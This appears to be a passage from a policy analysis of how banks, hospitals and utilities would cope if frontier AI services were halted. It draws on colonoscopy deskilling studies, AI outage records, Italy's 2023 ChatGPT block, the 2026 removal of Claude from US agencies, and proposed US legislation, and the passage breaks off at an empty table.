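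People have to do the work until the new model is ready. By the formula above, a 23-day switch with a one-day tolerance requires capacity for 958 alerts a day, or 80 analysts. If the bank has already done the testing and obtained the approvals, and can switch within a day, it needs capacity for only 500, or 42 analysts, two more than the 40 it has. Preparing the switch in advance would be far cheaper for this bank than doubling the team, though someone would have to repeat the tests whenever the alerts or the model changed.

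### Whether people keep the skill

The capacity *C* is what staff can do unaided today, and it may fall after years of working with AI. Quality may fall too, but this is harder to notice because a doctor who misses more can still see every patient on time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. These detectors are narrow image models that would keep running in a shutdown of frontier AI, but the studies are still useful because they measure how people perform when they have to work without AI after using it.

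Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. Zhou (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

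A fall of six percentage points means that in every 1,000 unaided examinations, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients than before. However, they found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and those are the ones most likely to become cancer. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, which is too few to compare.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the detector arrived, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they might only have changed their habits. Zhou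 adds that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

Budzyń and two co-authors accepted much of this when they replied to letters about the study, and wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also treats the result as an early signal.

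A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detector, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

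| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the detector than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

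Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If that is right, the Polish figure is closer to what would happen in the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian figure is closer to what would happen in the following months. Nobody has yet followed the same doctors through both periods.

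Other evidence points towards little harm, or even some benefit. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though doctors may have been improving anyway over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with a detector scored better on quality measures, but it studied only six. An October 2026 review of five trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, still called the effect of such training on later unaided work the priority question for research.

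An operator therefore shouldn't assume that its staff have either lost or kept their skills. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. They don't regard every change in skill as harmful, since a doctor who no longer has to scan each frame for polyps may focus on parts of the bowel that are hard to see. The change becomes unsafe when the AI is missing and nobody has kept up the older skill.

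Such tracking requires many cases. To reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it, so it would learn very little about detection from one AI-off week. It could still learn how fast its staff work unaided, since a few dozen cases are usually enough for that. A national registry like Norway's is better suited to tracking detection rates, provided doctors record whether the AI was on.

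## What outages and forced withdrawals have shown

Few operators have switched off their AI on purpose, but AI services often fail, and governments have sometimes forced people to stop using one. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude in 2026. The people affected had not prepared for these interruptions as they might for a planned test. So far the interruptions have provided little evidence about banks, utilities or hospitals, so failures of ordinary software are a useful comparison.

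### How often AI services fail

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software companies between January 2025 and October 2026. Its sources include the companies' status pages, monitoring sites and news reports. OpenAI had 175 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted one to 24 hours. These totaled 887 hours, or about five hours each. Anthropic had 303, averaging just under three hours. At least one of the 17 model developers in the register was having such a disruption 14% of the time.

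Disruptions in this register include periods when only some requests failed or took too long, so the services were completely unusable for less time than these totals suggest. For example, during an outage of about four hours in early 2026, people couldn't log in to Claude's website or its coding tool, but businesses that connected their own software directly to the model could still use it. A hospital whose vendor used that direct connection might not have noticed the outage.

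The longest outages of the main services have lasted hours, not weeks. ChatGPT was disrupted for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI traced the problem to a routine server update. OpenAI and Anthropic also had 18 incidents that lasted more than a day, but Wu excluded them because they affected administrative and compliance functions. The Chinese company Moonshot filed 35 consecutive hourly reports about one failure of its Kimi service in July 2026, so the failure probably lasted about a day and a half.

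Several AI services can fail together. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Wu found that 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause came from a cloud supplier, though 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause.

No published account seems to link any of these outages to failed payments, a blackout or harm to a patient. This is mildly reassuring, because if an essential service stopped every time a model did, people would have noticed by now. But smaller effects could easily go unrecorded. Financial authorities have trouble identifying incidents that involve AI, and a clinician who types notes for three hours because the AI scribe is down has no reason to report it.

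### Trading while ChatGPT was down

Stock markets record every trade, so researchers can look for unreported effects of an outage. Cheng, Lin and Zhao compared trading during ChatGPT outages with normal trading in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2025). Volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where they did the research.

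The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with many short-term institutional investors, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Both results fit the idea that investors were using ChatGPT to process news. Prices also moved less during the outages, which the researchers take to mean that fewer well-informed people were trading.

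Heavy demand can itself cause an outage, so busy days could produce a misleading result. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, a separate study by He, compared five-minute periods inside and outside ChatGPT outages and found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages. The study addressed part of the problem by leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements, and the result held.

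The exchange worked normally throughout. Some investors chose to trade later or not at all, but neither study shows that anyone was unable to trade. The loss in a halt would probably be in productivity, because investors would take longer to understand the news. Cheng and colleagues also found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run, and a halt could reverse that gain. The 2023 figures may understate the current effect, because many more investors now use AI.

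Wu's study separates writing software from running it, using 2025 and 2026 data from Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade cryptocurrencies. The blockchain records both the trades and the release of new trading programs, so Wu could see what happened to each when the developers' AI tools failed. Wu compared days with and without outages, adjusting for the month and the day of the week.

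| After an eight-hour AI disruption | Operators releasing new trading programs, compared with the usual number |
|---|---|
| Same day | 33% fewer |
| Next day | 18% fewer |
| Two days later | 34% fewer |
| Three days later | 23% more |

The next-day fall and the later rise are within the margin of error. Over all four days, releases fell by about 15%, with a range from almost nothing to 31%. Arbitrage programs already in use, which profit from price differences between markets, traded at 99% of their usual rate during outages.

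This supports the expectation that software keeps running without the AI that helped write it, but that changes to it have to wait. A bank may take weeks to test and install a change, so it would hardly notice an eight-hour delay.

The trading programs were also unlikely to depend on a frontier model while running, because they have to react within milliseconds and a request to a cloud-hosted model takes seconds. We therefore cannot infer from their survival whether services that call a model for every case, such as a bank's customer-service agent, would keep working without one.

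A study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Wu cites, found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, presumably because they had learned from its suggestions. This is the opposite of the skill loss that worries some doctors, but an outage of a few hours is too short to show how long the benefit would last.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

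On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded. Italian programmers lost the tool while programmers in neighbouring countries kept it, so researchers could compare the two groups.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how output changed in Italy and subtracted the change in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new software version fell by about 50% in the first two working days, but the effect disappeared by the third.

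That well-known result concerns releases, which are rare. On an average day only 2.4% of these users released anything, so halving the rate means a fall of 1.2 percentage points. Their total GitHub activity did not change significantly, and users without an organisation showed no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and studied the four working days after the block. They found no significant change in overall output, but programmers closed roughly a third fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks). Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners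 down, or that it had been distracting them.

Other researchers did find a loss. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports an 8.7% fall in Italian programmers' productivity immediately after the block.

The three estimates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things, and a few days of data aren't enough to show which is most accurate.

The block also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that their forecasts became less accurate and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

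Italians quickly found ways around the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and faded over the next three. Use of a harder-to-detect version of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI.

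These workarounds would not help in a service shutdown. A VPN gets a user past a national block only if the model is still running somewhere else, and Copilot would stop along with ChatGPT. Many organisations also forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so a bank or hospital probably couldn't have used them even in 2023. The Italian case shows how people adapt when one product disappears in one country four months after its launch, before many of them could have come to depend on it.

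### The removal of Claude from US agencies

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop immediately and only the Pentagon had six months, while FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* described a six-month deadline for agencies in general. The Hill (2026) reported that nearly three weeks after the order, some agencies had still received no formal guidance beyond Trump's social media post.

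Agencies therefore moved at very different speeds:

| Agency | What it used Claude for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Engineers moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini within days |
| State Department | A chatbot for drafting, summaries and translation, with thousands of users | The department switched the chatbot to an OpenAI model within days |
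| Health department (HHS) | A general assistant for staff | Staff lost access and had to use ChatGPT or Gemini |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS | Elsa, a tool that helps staff review scientific studies | Gemini became the main model, with Claude still available at first |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one in a pilot and one planned | NASA said it would meet the six-month limit |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting, summaries and decision support, still in testing | The office stopped and expected no effect on its work |

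The Treasury's spokesman told FedScoop that the change had "proceeded easily". Switching was simple for the State Department because it had built its chatbot to work with several models. But being able to switch quickly doesn't guarantee equal quality, and The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called the replacement model, GPT-4.1, outdated.

HHS had the worst experience. Its AI leaders received notice less than an hour after Trump's post, according to The Hill, and thousands of employees had a few hours to save their work. Some lost chats and code. One anonymous FDA employee, who still had access to Claude through the agency's Elsa tool at the time, told NOTUS (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*) that Claude had "no substitute" for serious scientific work and that the decision would waste 18 months of effort, including a year of training reviewers to write prompts.

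Much of the loss at HHS came from the lack of notice. With a week's warning, staff could have exported their chats and code, though they would still have had to learn another tool. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping copies of prompts and unfinished work outside the supplier's system.

The removal also tested the government's records. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite its 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, listed a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon's cloud, so an official looking only for contracts with Anthropic would have missed it.

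Among the organizations removing Claude, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which support a large part of the US mortgage market, were the closest to critical finance. They were ending all use of Anthropic's products, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. The article does not describe how they had used the products, and the removal does not seem to have disrupted mortgages. At the Pentagon, swapping the model would take minutes and retraining its users would take much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

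A court paused the order on 26 March, four weeks after it began. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, removed Claude on the first day and restored it after the ruling. The pause came before the six-month limit expired, so it is unclear how long a complete removal would have taken.

FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that civilian agencies were buying and using Claude again by September. In October HHS announced that it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition, because only Claude could meet its needs. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government purchasing, said this looked like an admission of dependence, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with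 Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that GSA expanded its own deal with the company a week later, with a 40% discount on usage.

The HHS notice is weaker evidence of dependence than it sounds. HHS defined its need as continuing the existing Claude service, which only Claude can do. Rival products also do the tasks HHS listed, such as chat, drafting and summaries, and in March the department had told its staff to use those products. Tillipman suspected that HHS mainly wanted to avoid the trouble of switching. Officials can therefore call a tool irreplaceable when they mean that replacing it would be inconvenient, and firms that rate their own suppliers may do the same.

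Anthropic's suspension of its two newest models in June 2026 was faster but narrower, because customers could go back to older models. For them, it was more like losing the last few months of releases than losing the service.

### When ordinary software failed

Three failures of ordinary software stopped work in banks and hospitals, but the AI interruptions apparently have not. None of them is known to have caused a blackout.

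| Event | What stopped | What people did instead | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals, banks and airlines | Used paper, postponed appointments and cancelled flights | Hours to days for most organisations |
| Change Healthcare attack, February 2024 | Insurance claims and payments for US hospitals, doctors and pharmacies | Sent claims on paper, used insurers' websites, switched to competitors and borrowed money | Weeks for the main services, about nine months for the last ones |
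| Amazon cloud outage, October 2025 | Apps and websites, including those of several banks | Mostly waited, or used a branch or phone line | About 15 hours |

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent out a faulty update that made computers crash and crash again on restarting. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already installed it. Technicians often had to visit each machine and delete a file by hand. CrowdStrike said 97% of the affected systems were working again six days later.

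In England, the failure took down a record system that many family doctors use. Practices went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions, which patients had to take to the pharmacy themselves. In Boston, Mass General Brigham cancelled non-urgent operations and visits for the day but kept treating emergencies. The manual fallbacks protected the most urgent patients by reducing other work, but a hospital can't do that for months without harming people who are waiting.

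The Change Healthcare outage is the most useful comparison for a long halt because it lasted for weeks. The company passes claims and payments between insurers and healthcare providers. It disconnected its systems on 21 February 2024 after a ransomware attack. Pharmacies could not check what patients' insurance would cover, so some patients had to pay the full price or leave without their medicine.

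Hospitals could still treat patients but had trouble getting paid. In an American Hospital Association survey the following month, 94% of hospitals reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting treatment approved. Competitors offered the same service, but many hospitals found switching difficult because they had to connect new software and register again with insurers. UnitedHealth (Change's parent company) and the government advanced billions of dollars to keep hospitals and doctors in business.

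The paper fallback worked but was too slow for the normal volume, and money covered the gap. If hospitals lost the AI that suggests billing codes, the claims network would still run, so the damage should be smaller.

The Amazon outage began late on 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, in a group of data centres in northern Virginia. An automated system deleted the network address of an important database service, so other software could no longer find it. The automation could not correct the error, so engineers restored the address by hand. That took about three hours, but other services that had failed in the meantime did not recover until the following afternoon.

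Customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain had trouble with their banks' apps, although the fault was on another continent. The AI search company Perplexity also went down. An operator relying on Perplexity to help staff through an Amazon failure would have lost both at once. Common-mode failures like this also make a second AI supplier less useful than it looks.

### From an outage to a halt

None of these events resembles a service shutdown in every respect.

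| | AI outage | Removal of Claude | Failure of ordinary software | Service shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | From a few hours to six months | None | None, or months if planned |
| Length | Usually hours | Four weeks before the court order | Hours to months | Probably months |
| Competing frontier models | Usually available | Available | Mostly available | Off |
| Ordinary computer systems | Running | Running | Partly down | Running, unless whole data centres power down |

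A training or release halt would differ even more, because existing models would keep running. Outages are therefore no guide to either.

The investors who stopped trading and the programmers who delayed a release during an outage expected ChatGPT or Claude to return within hours, so postponing the work was often sensible. In a shutdown of several months, they would have to do the work another way or give it up. Daily losses during an outage can therefore overstate daily losses in a longer halt, because people haven't yet tried to adapt.

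On the other hand, short outages don't reveal problems that build up over time. A clean record during outages shows only that the fallback lasts as long as the longest one. By the capacity formula, the bank with 40 analysts and 1,000 alerts a day could manage for 0.9 days before new alerts waited longer than its one-day limit. It could stay within that limit through every five-hour outage in a year and still exceed it on the first day of a longer shutdown.

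The quick recoveries are also less encouraging than they look, because they depended on regaining access to the same frontier model or switching to another. Italian programmers used VPNs and Copilot, and the Treasury's engineers moved to Codex and Gemini. A service shutdown would close all of these routes. Operators would still have any open-weight models they had already tested, and the fallbacks that doctors and hospitals used after the CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare outages, such as working on paper, postponing care and borrowing money.

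A planned shutdown could be easier in that operators would have time to prepare. HHS staff lost work because they had only hours to save it, and hospitals had no time to connect to another claims network before Change went down. With several months' notice, operators could save their prompts and data, set up an open-weight model, and hire or retrain staff. But they might not, since many agencies waited for formal guidance before acting on a presidential order.

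Operators could learn more from outages they already experience. A bank could take the outage times from its AI supplier's status page and compare the number of alerts its analysts cleared in those hours with the number they cleared at the same time of day in the previous three weeks. Wu uses a similar comparison for trading. If analysts normally clear 100 alerts an hour with AI and 50 during outages, the bank has a first estimate of how many they can clear without AI, and it doesn't need to run an exercise to get it.

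The bank would have to confirm that its own tool was down, because a status page may describe a fault that affected only other customers. It should also record which alerts the analysts set aside. If they left the hard ones until the AI came back, 50 an hour overestimates how fast they would work in a shutdown, when they would have to clear those too.

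## Sorting integrations by the disruption a halt would cause

A bank can learn from its outage log how its own staff would cope, but a government considering a halt has to compare uses of AI across sectors, including many that nobody has tested. The table below covers ten integrations. "Time to harm" is how long it would take for someone to suffer if the AI stopped and staff turned to the fallback. A dagger (†) marks an answer that is inferred, for instance from how such products usually work. Every entry in the last column is a judgement.

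| Integration | Critical? | Frontier model? | Best fallback | Time to harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summaries when nurses change shift | Yes† | Probably† | Spoken handover and reading the charts† | Hours† | Weak |
| Bank's customer-service agent | For some customers† | Probably† | Call-centre staff† | Hours† | Weak |
| Writing and testing urgent security patches | Yes | Usually† | Engineers who know the program† | Days† | Weak |
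| Summarising money-laundering alerts | Yes† | Often† | Analysts, or an open-weight model already tested† | Days† | Weak |
| Checking requests to take grid equipment out of service | Yes | Unknown | Analysts, for about 40 hours of work a day | Weeks† | Moderate |
| Notes from recorded medical visits | Not at first† | Often† | Typing or dictation | Weeks† | Strong on time saved, weak on harm |
| Stroke and bleed alerts on brain scans | Yes | No | Radiologists read every scan in the usual order | Hours | Strong |
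| Sepsis score | Yes | No | Nurses' own checks, or a score they add up by hand | Hours | Strong |
| Next-day electricity demand forecast | Yes | No† | An older forecast and more reserve† | Hours† | Moderate |
| Card-fraud score | Yes† | No† | Fixed rules or an older model† | Hours† | Weak |

A service shutdown could stop the first six integrations. Of the 24 answers about them, 19 are inferences, compared with 7 of the 16 about the other four. The evidence is best for the AI that would keep running after a halt on frontier models, partly because researchers have studied sepsis scores and scan-reading tools for years. The survey that found chart summaries at a third of American hospitals with AI did not cover how nurses would manage without them.

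### The same table under three halts

None of the ten integrations would stop working on the first day of a training halt. Over the following year, the models would become outdated at different rates. Security patching would probably suffer first, because attackers keep finding flaws that the model has never seen. A note-writing assistant would need the names of new drugs, which its vendor could probably supply as a list. Operators could keep retraining the sepsis score.

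A release halt would look the same at first, but it would create an additional problem for patching. Developers might hold a model that finds more flaws than the one their customers are using, while attackers abroad could be using newer open-weight models that an American rule doesn't cover.

In a service shutdown, losing chart summaries would cause the most disruption because a hospital can't postpone a change of shift, and some nurses would take over patients without a summary that same evening. The bank's agent would fail just as quickly, but most of its customers could wait. Patching and money-laundering checks would build up a backlog over days, and the grid operator could postpone maintenance for longer. Note-writing ranks last of the six, although it is the most common hospital use.

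An order to power down whole data centres would change the ranking. A card-fraud score that a bank runs in one of them would stop too, and would move close to the top. The hospital's sepsis score would keep its rank if it runs on the hospital's own servers.

### Ranking by the lowest mark

Each integration in the table is scored from 0 to 3 on four things: how critical the task is, how much it needs a frontier model, how inadequate the fallback is, and how quickly harm would follow a halt. Integrations are ranked by their lowest score, with ties broken by time to harm. A halt disrupts a service only if all four conditions are present, so a single zero rules out disruption.

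Adding up the marks, which is the more usual method, gives the wrong answer here. The sepsis score gets 3, 0, 1 and 3, a total of 7, while note-writing gets 1, 3, 1 and 1, a total of 6. Ranked by total, the sepsis score is the greater worry in a service shutdown, even though it would keep running. Different weights wouldn't solve the problem, because any weight on criticality gives the sepsis score points for a failure that the shutdown doesn't cause.

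A fallback's overall score should be its lowest score on any single check. A bank with clear instructions and a recent rehearsal but no analysts on the night shift has no fallback at night, even if its average score is high.

Unknown answers get a 3 until someone finds out, because a middling score would reward operators for not asking their vendors. The grid operator's request checker therefore counts as dependent on a frontier model, although neither the operator nor the vendor has named the models it uses.

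A weakness of this method is that one mistaken zero removes an integration from the list. Operators should therefore check the zeros most carefully, especially those for frontier models, because a vendor's next upgrade could make those zeros wrong.

### What the proposals would switch off

Most proposals to restrain AI target new models. In 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalls in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The signatories meant a pause in training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using existing models. Sanders's bill of March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, would leave existing data centres alone, though customers might pay more if demand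 outgrew their capacity.

Several newer American proposals, none of them law, could affect models already in service. The clearest case is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. Its sponsors want "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

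For a hospital or bank that uses the affected model, such an order could amount to a service shutdown without notice. Unlike in a general shutdown, a second supplier would be useful because other developers' models would still be available. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The government could therefore stop a model well before it had most of the information that the act is meant to provide.

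The draft would also let a federal AI centre limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. Customers would notice this as slower upgrades.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so any model that failed to get it would face a release halt. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so customers might notice little change. The third bill they compare, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three overrides stronger state laws, so a hospital group that works in several states might lose access to a model in only some of them.

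Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), it would allow a ban on releasing or using a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A judge in Washington would decide. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

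The draft covers use as well as release, so it could apply to services already in operation. The threshold concerns harm the model might do. If hospitals were using the model for shift handovers, a judge would also want to know how many patients might be hurt by switching it off, which nobody could currently tell them.

### Whether the superintelligence ban covers today's models

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. Three of its parts matter for running services.

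The first is a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The change makes the definition less likely to cover a model already on sale.

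The second part would pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This is a training halt with a limit ten times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. A developer could still train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which would help operators who want a newer open-weight model as a fallback. The pause would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Developers and sellers of advanced AI would then need a federal charter. An operator should ask whether its supplier could keep selling existing models while waiting for a charter.

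The dispute is about the third part. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers.

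Reason then quotes the sponsors' press release, which says today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. If both statements are true, the bill would outlaw models that banks and hospitals already use. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period that ended in October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

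Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But a law could spare most AI and still ban the frontier models. A better defence is that "automate" could mean doing all AI research without people, which would be a much higher threshold than helping with it. The press release isn't part of the bill, and a court might give it little weight.

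Reason's reading of the quoted wording is the more natural one, even if the sponsors didn't intend it. The uncertainty alone could interrupt services. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports sentences of up to 20 years in some cases, so a developer's lawyers might well advise withdrawing a model until the new department had ruled on it. Anthropic was similarly cautious when it suspended two models in June.

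The word "possess" would matter most to an operator with a fallback. A hospital that keeps an open-weight model on its own machines as a fallback possesses that model. If the model showed one of the six traits, the hospital would lose it on the same day as the rented model. The signatories of June's open letter on cyber defence said that the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 had the hacking abilities that worried the government, so this could apply to existing open-weight models.

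Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would target one use of a model that may also be writing patches for a bank. The bank could keep using the model if the law banned only that use, but not if it banned every model capable of it.

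Some opponents of a ban object instead to the gains people would have to forgo. The think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Those gains are relevant to whether to have a training halt, but they do not show that any service would stop.

### Making a halt less disruptive, and what that costs

A government could make a service shutdown less disruptive in four ways. The drawbacks of each depend on whether the government wants the halt to prevent more capable models, to stop criminals from misusing current ones, or to switch off a model it thinks is dangerous in itself.

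**Notice** gives operators time to prepare a fallback. The invented bank with 1,000 money-laundering alerts a day needed 23 working days to move to an open-weight model, so five weeks' notice would be enough for the switch. Hiring and training another 40 analysts would take months.

Criminals could also use the models during those weeks. If developers could keep training, six months' notice would allow as much progress on well-specified tasks as a year at the earlier rate METR measured. A government can prevent that progress by stopping training on the first day and giving notice only for services. It can't give any notice if it believes the model is an immediate danger, which is when the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is meant to be used.

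Staged withdrawal would start with the uses that people can most easily do without. Note-writing could end in the first month, and chart summaries and patching in the last. But developers see accounts and requests, and often can't tell which task a request belongs to. A vendor may use one account for both its note-writing tool and its chart summaries. Someone would first have to list each integration separately, and hardly any authority has such a list.

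A simpler version would turn every AI service off for one day a week, then two, and so on. Operators would discover which fallbacks failed while they still had the AI for the rest of the week. The danger for supporters of a halt is that this process might never finish, because the last uses to go would be the ones that hurt most to lose, and their users would have had months to campaign to keep them.

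Exemptions would let existing AI services continue in critical work. They would prevent the most harm per model left running if they covered only the uses where a halt would hurt people within hours. Keeping them that narrow would be hard, since the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors include much of the economy and every vendor would have a reason to describe its product as critical. Exemptions also complicate inspection, because a data centre that is allowed to run models for hospitals is harder to check for secret training than one with the power off. If the concern is that the model itself is dangerous, an exemption leaves that danger in place.

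**Frozen older models** would remain available while newer ones were switched off. Keeping them available would barely weaken a training halt. For a government worried about misuse, an earlier cut-off date would remove more of the dangerous abilities but leave operators with weaker tools.

Many operators could accept a fairly early date. The State Department moved its chatbot to an older OpenAI model within days of losing Claude, and an assistant can draft notes adequately without the latest model. Patching is again the exception, because it relies on the same abilities that attackers want.

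If a government wants to prevent the development of more capable models, the least disruptive approach is to stop training immediately and leave released models running. Operators would then have years to prepare in case the government later decided to shut those models down too. A government has fewer choices if it fears a model already in use. It could keep an older model available for the few tasks where an interruption would cause harm within hours, provided it was confident that the older model was safe.

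### How fast dependence is growing

All of this assumes that a service shutdown will remain possible. Barnett worries that AI could spread so far through the economy that no government would dare to order one. Counting AI systems in control rooms understates the case for this worry, because dependence can also grow through staffing, appointment times and computer code, without anybody putting a frontier model in charge of anything. If a clinic books more patients or a bank doesn't replace retiring engineers because they use AI, they have become dependent on it without needing a safety regulator's approval.

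*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes the opposite view of critical work, arguing that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations have to test it, satisfy regulators and change how people work, and better models alone don't speed this up. If the essay is right, operators will have many years to build fallbacks, and a shutdown would mostly affect work that can wait.

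Both sides can find support in the figures:

| Faster | Slower |
|---|---|
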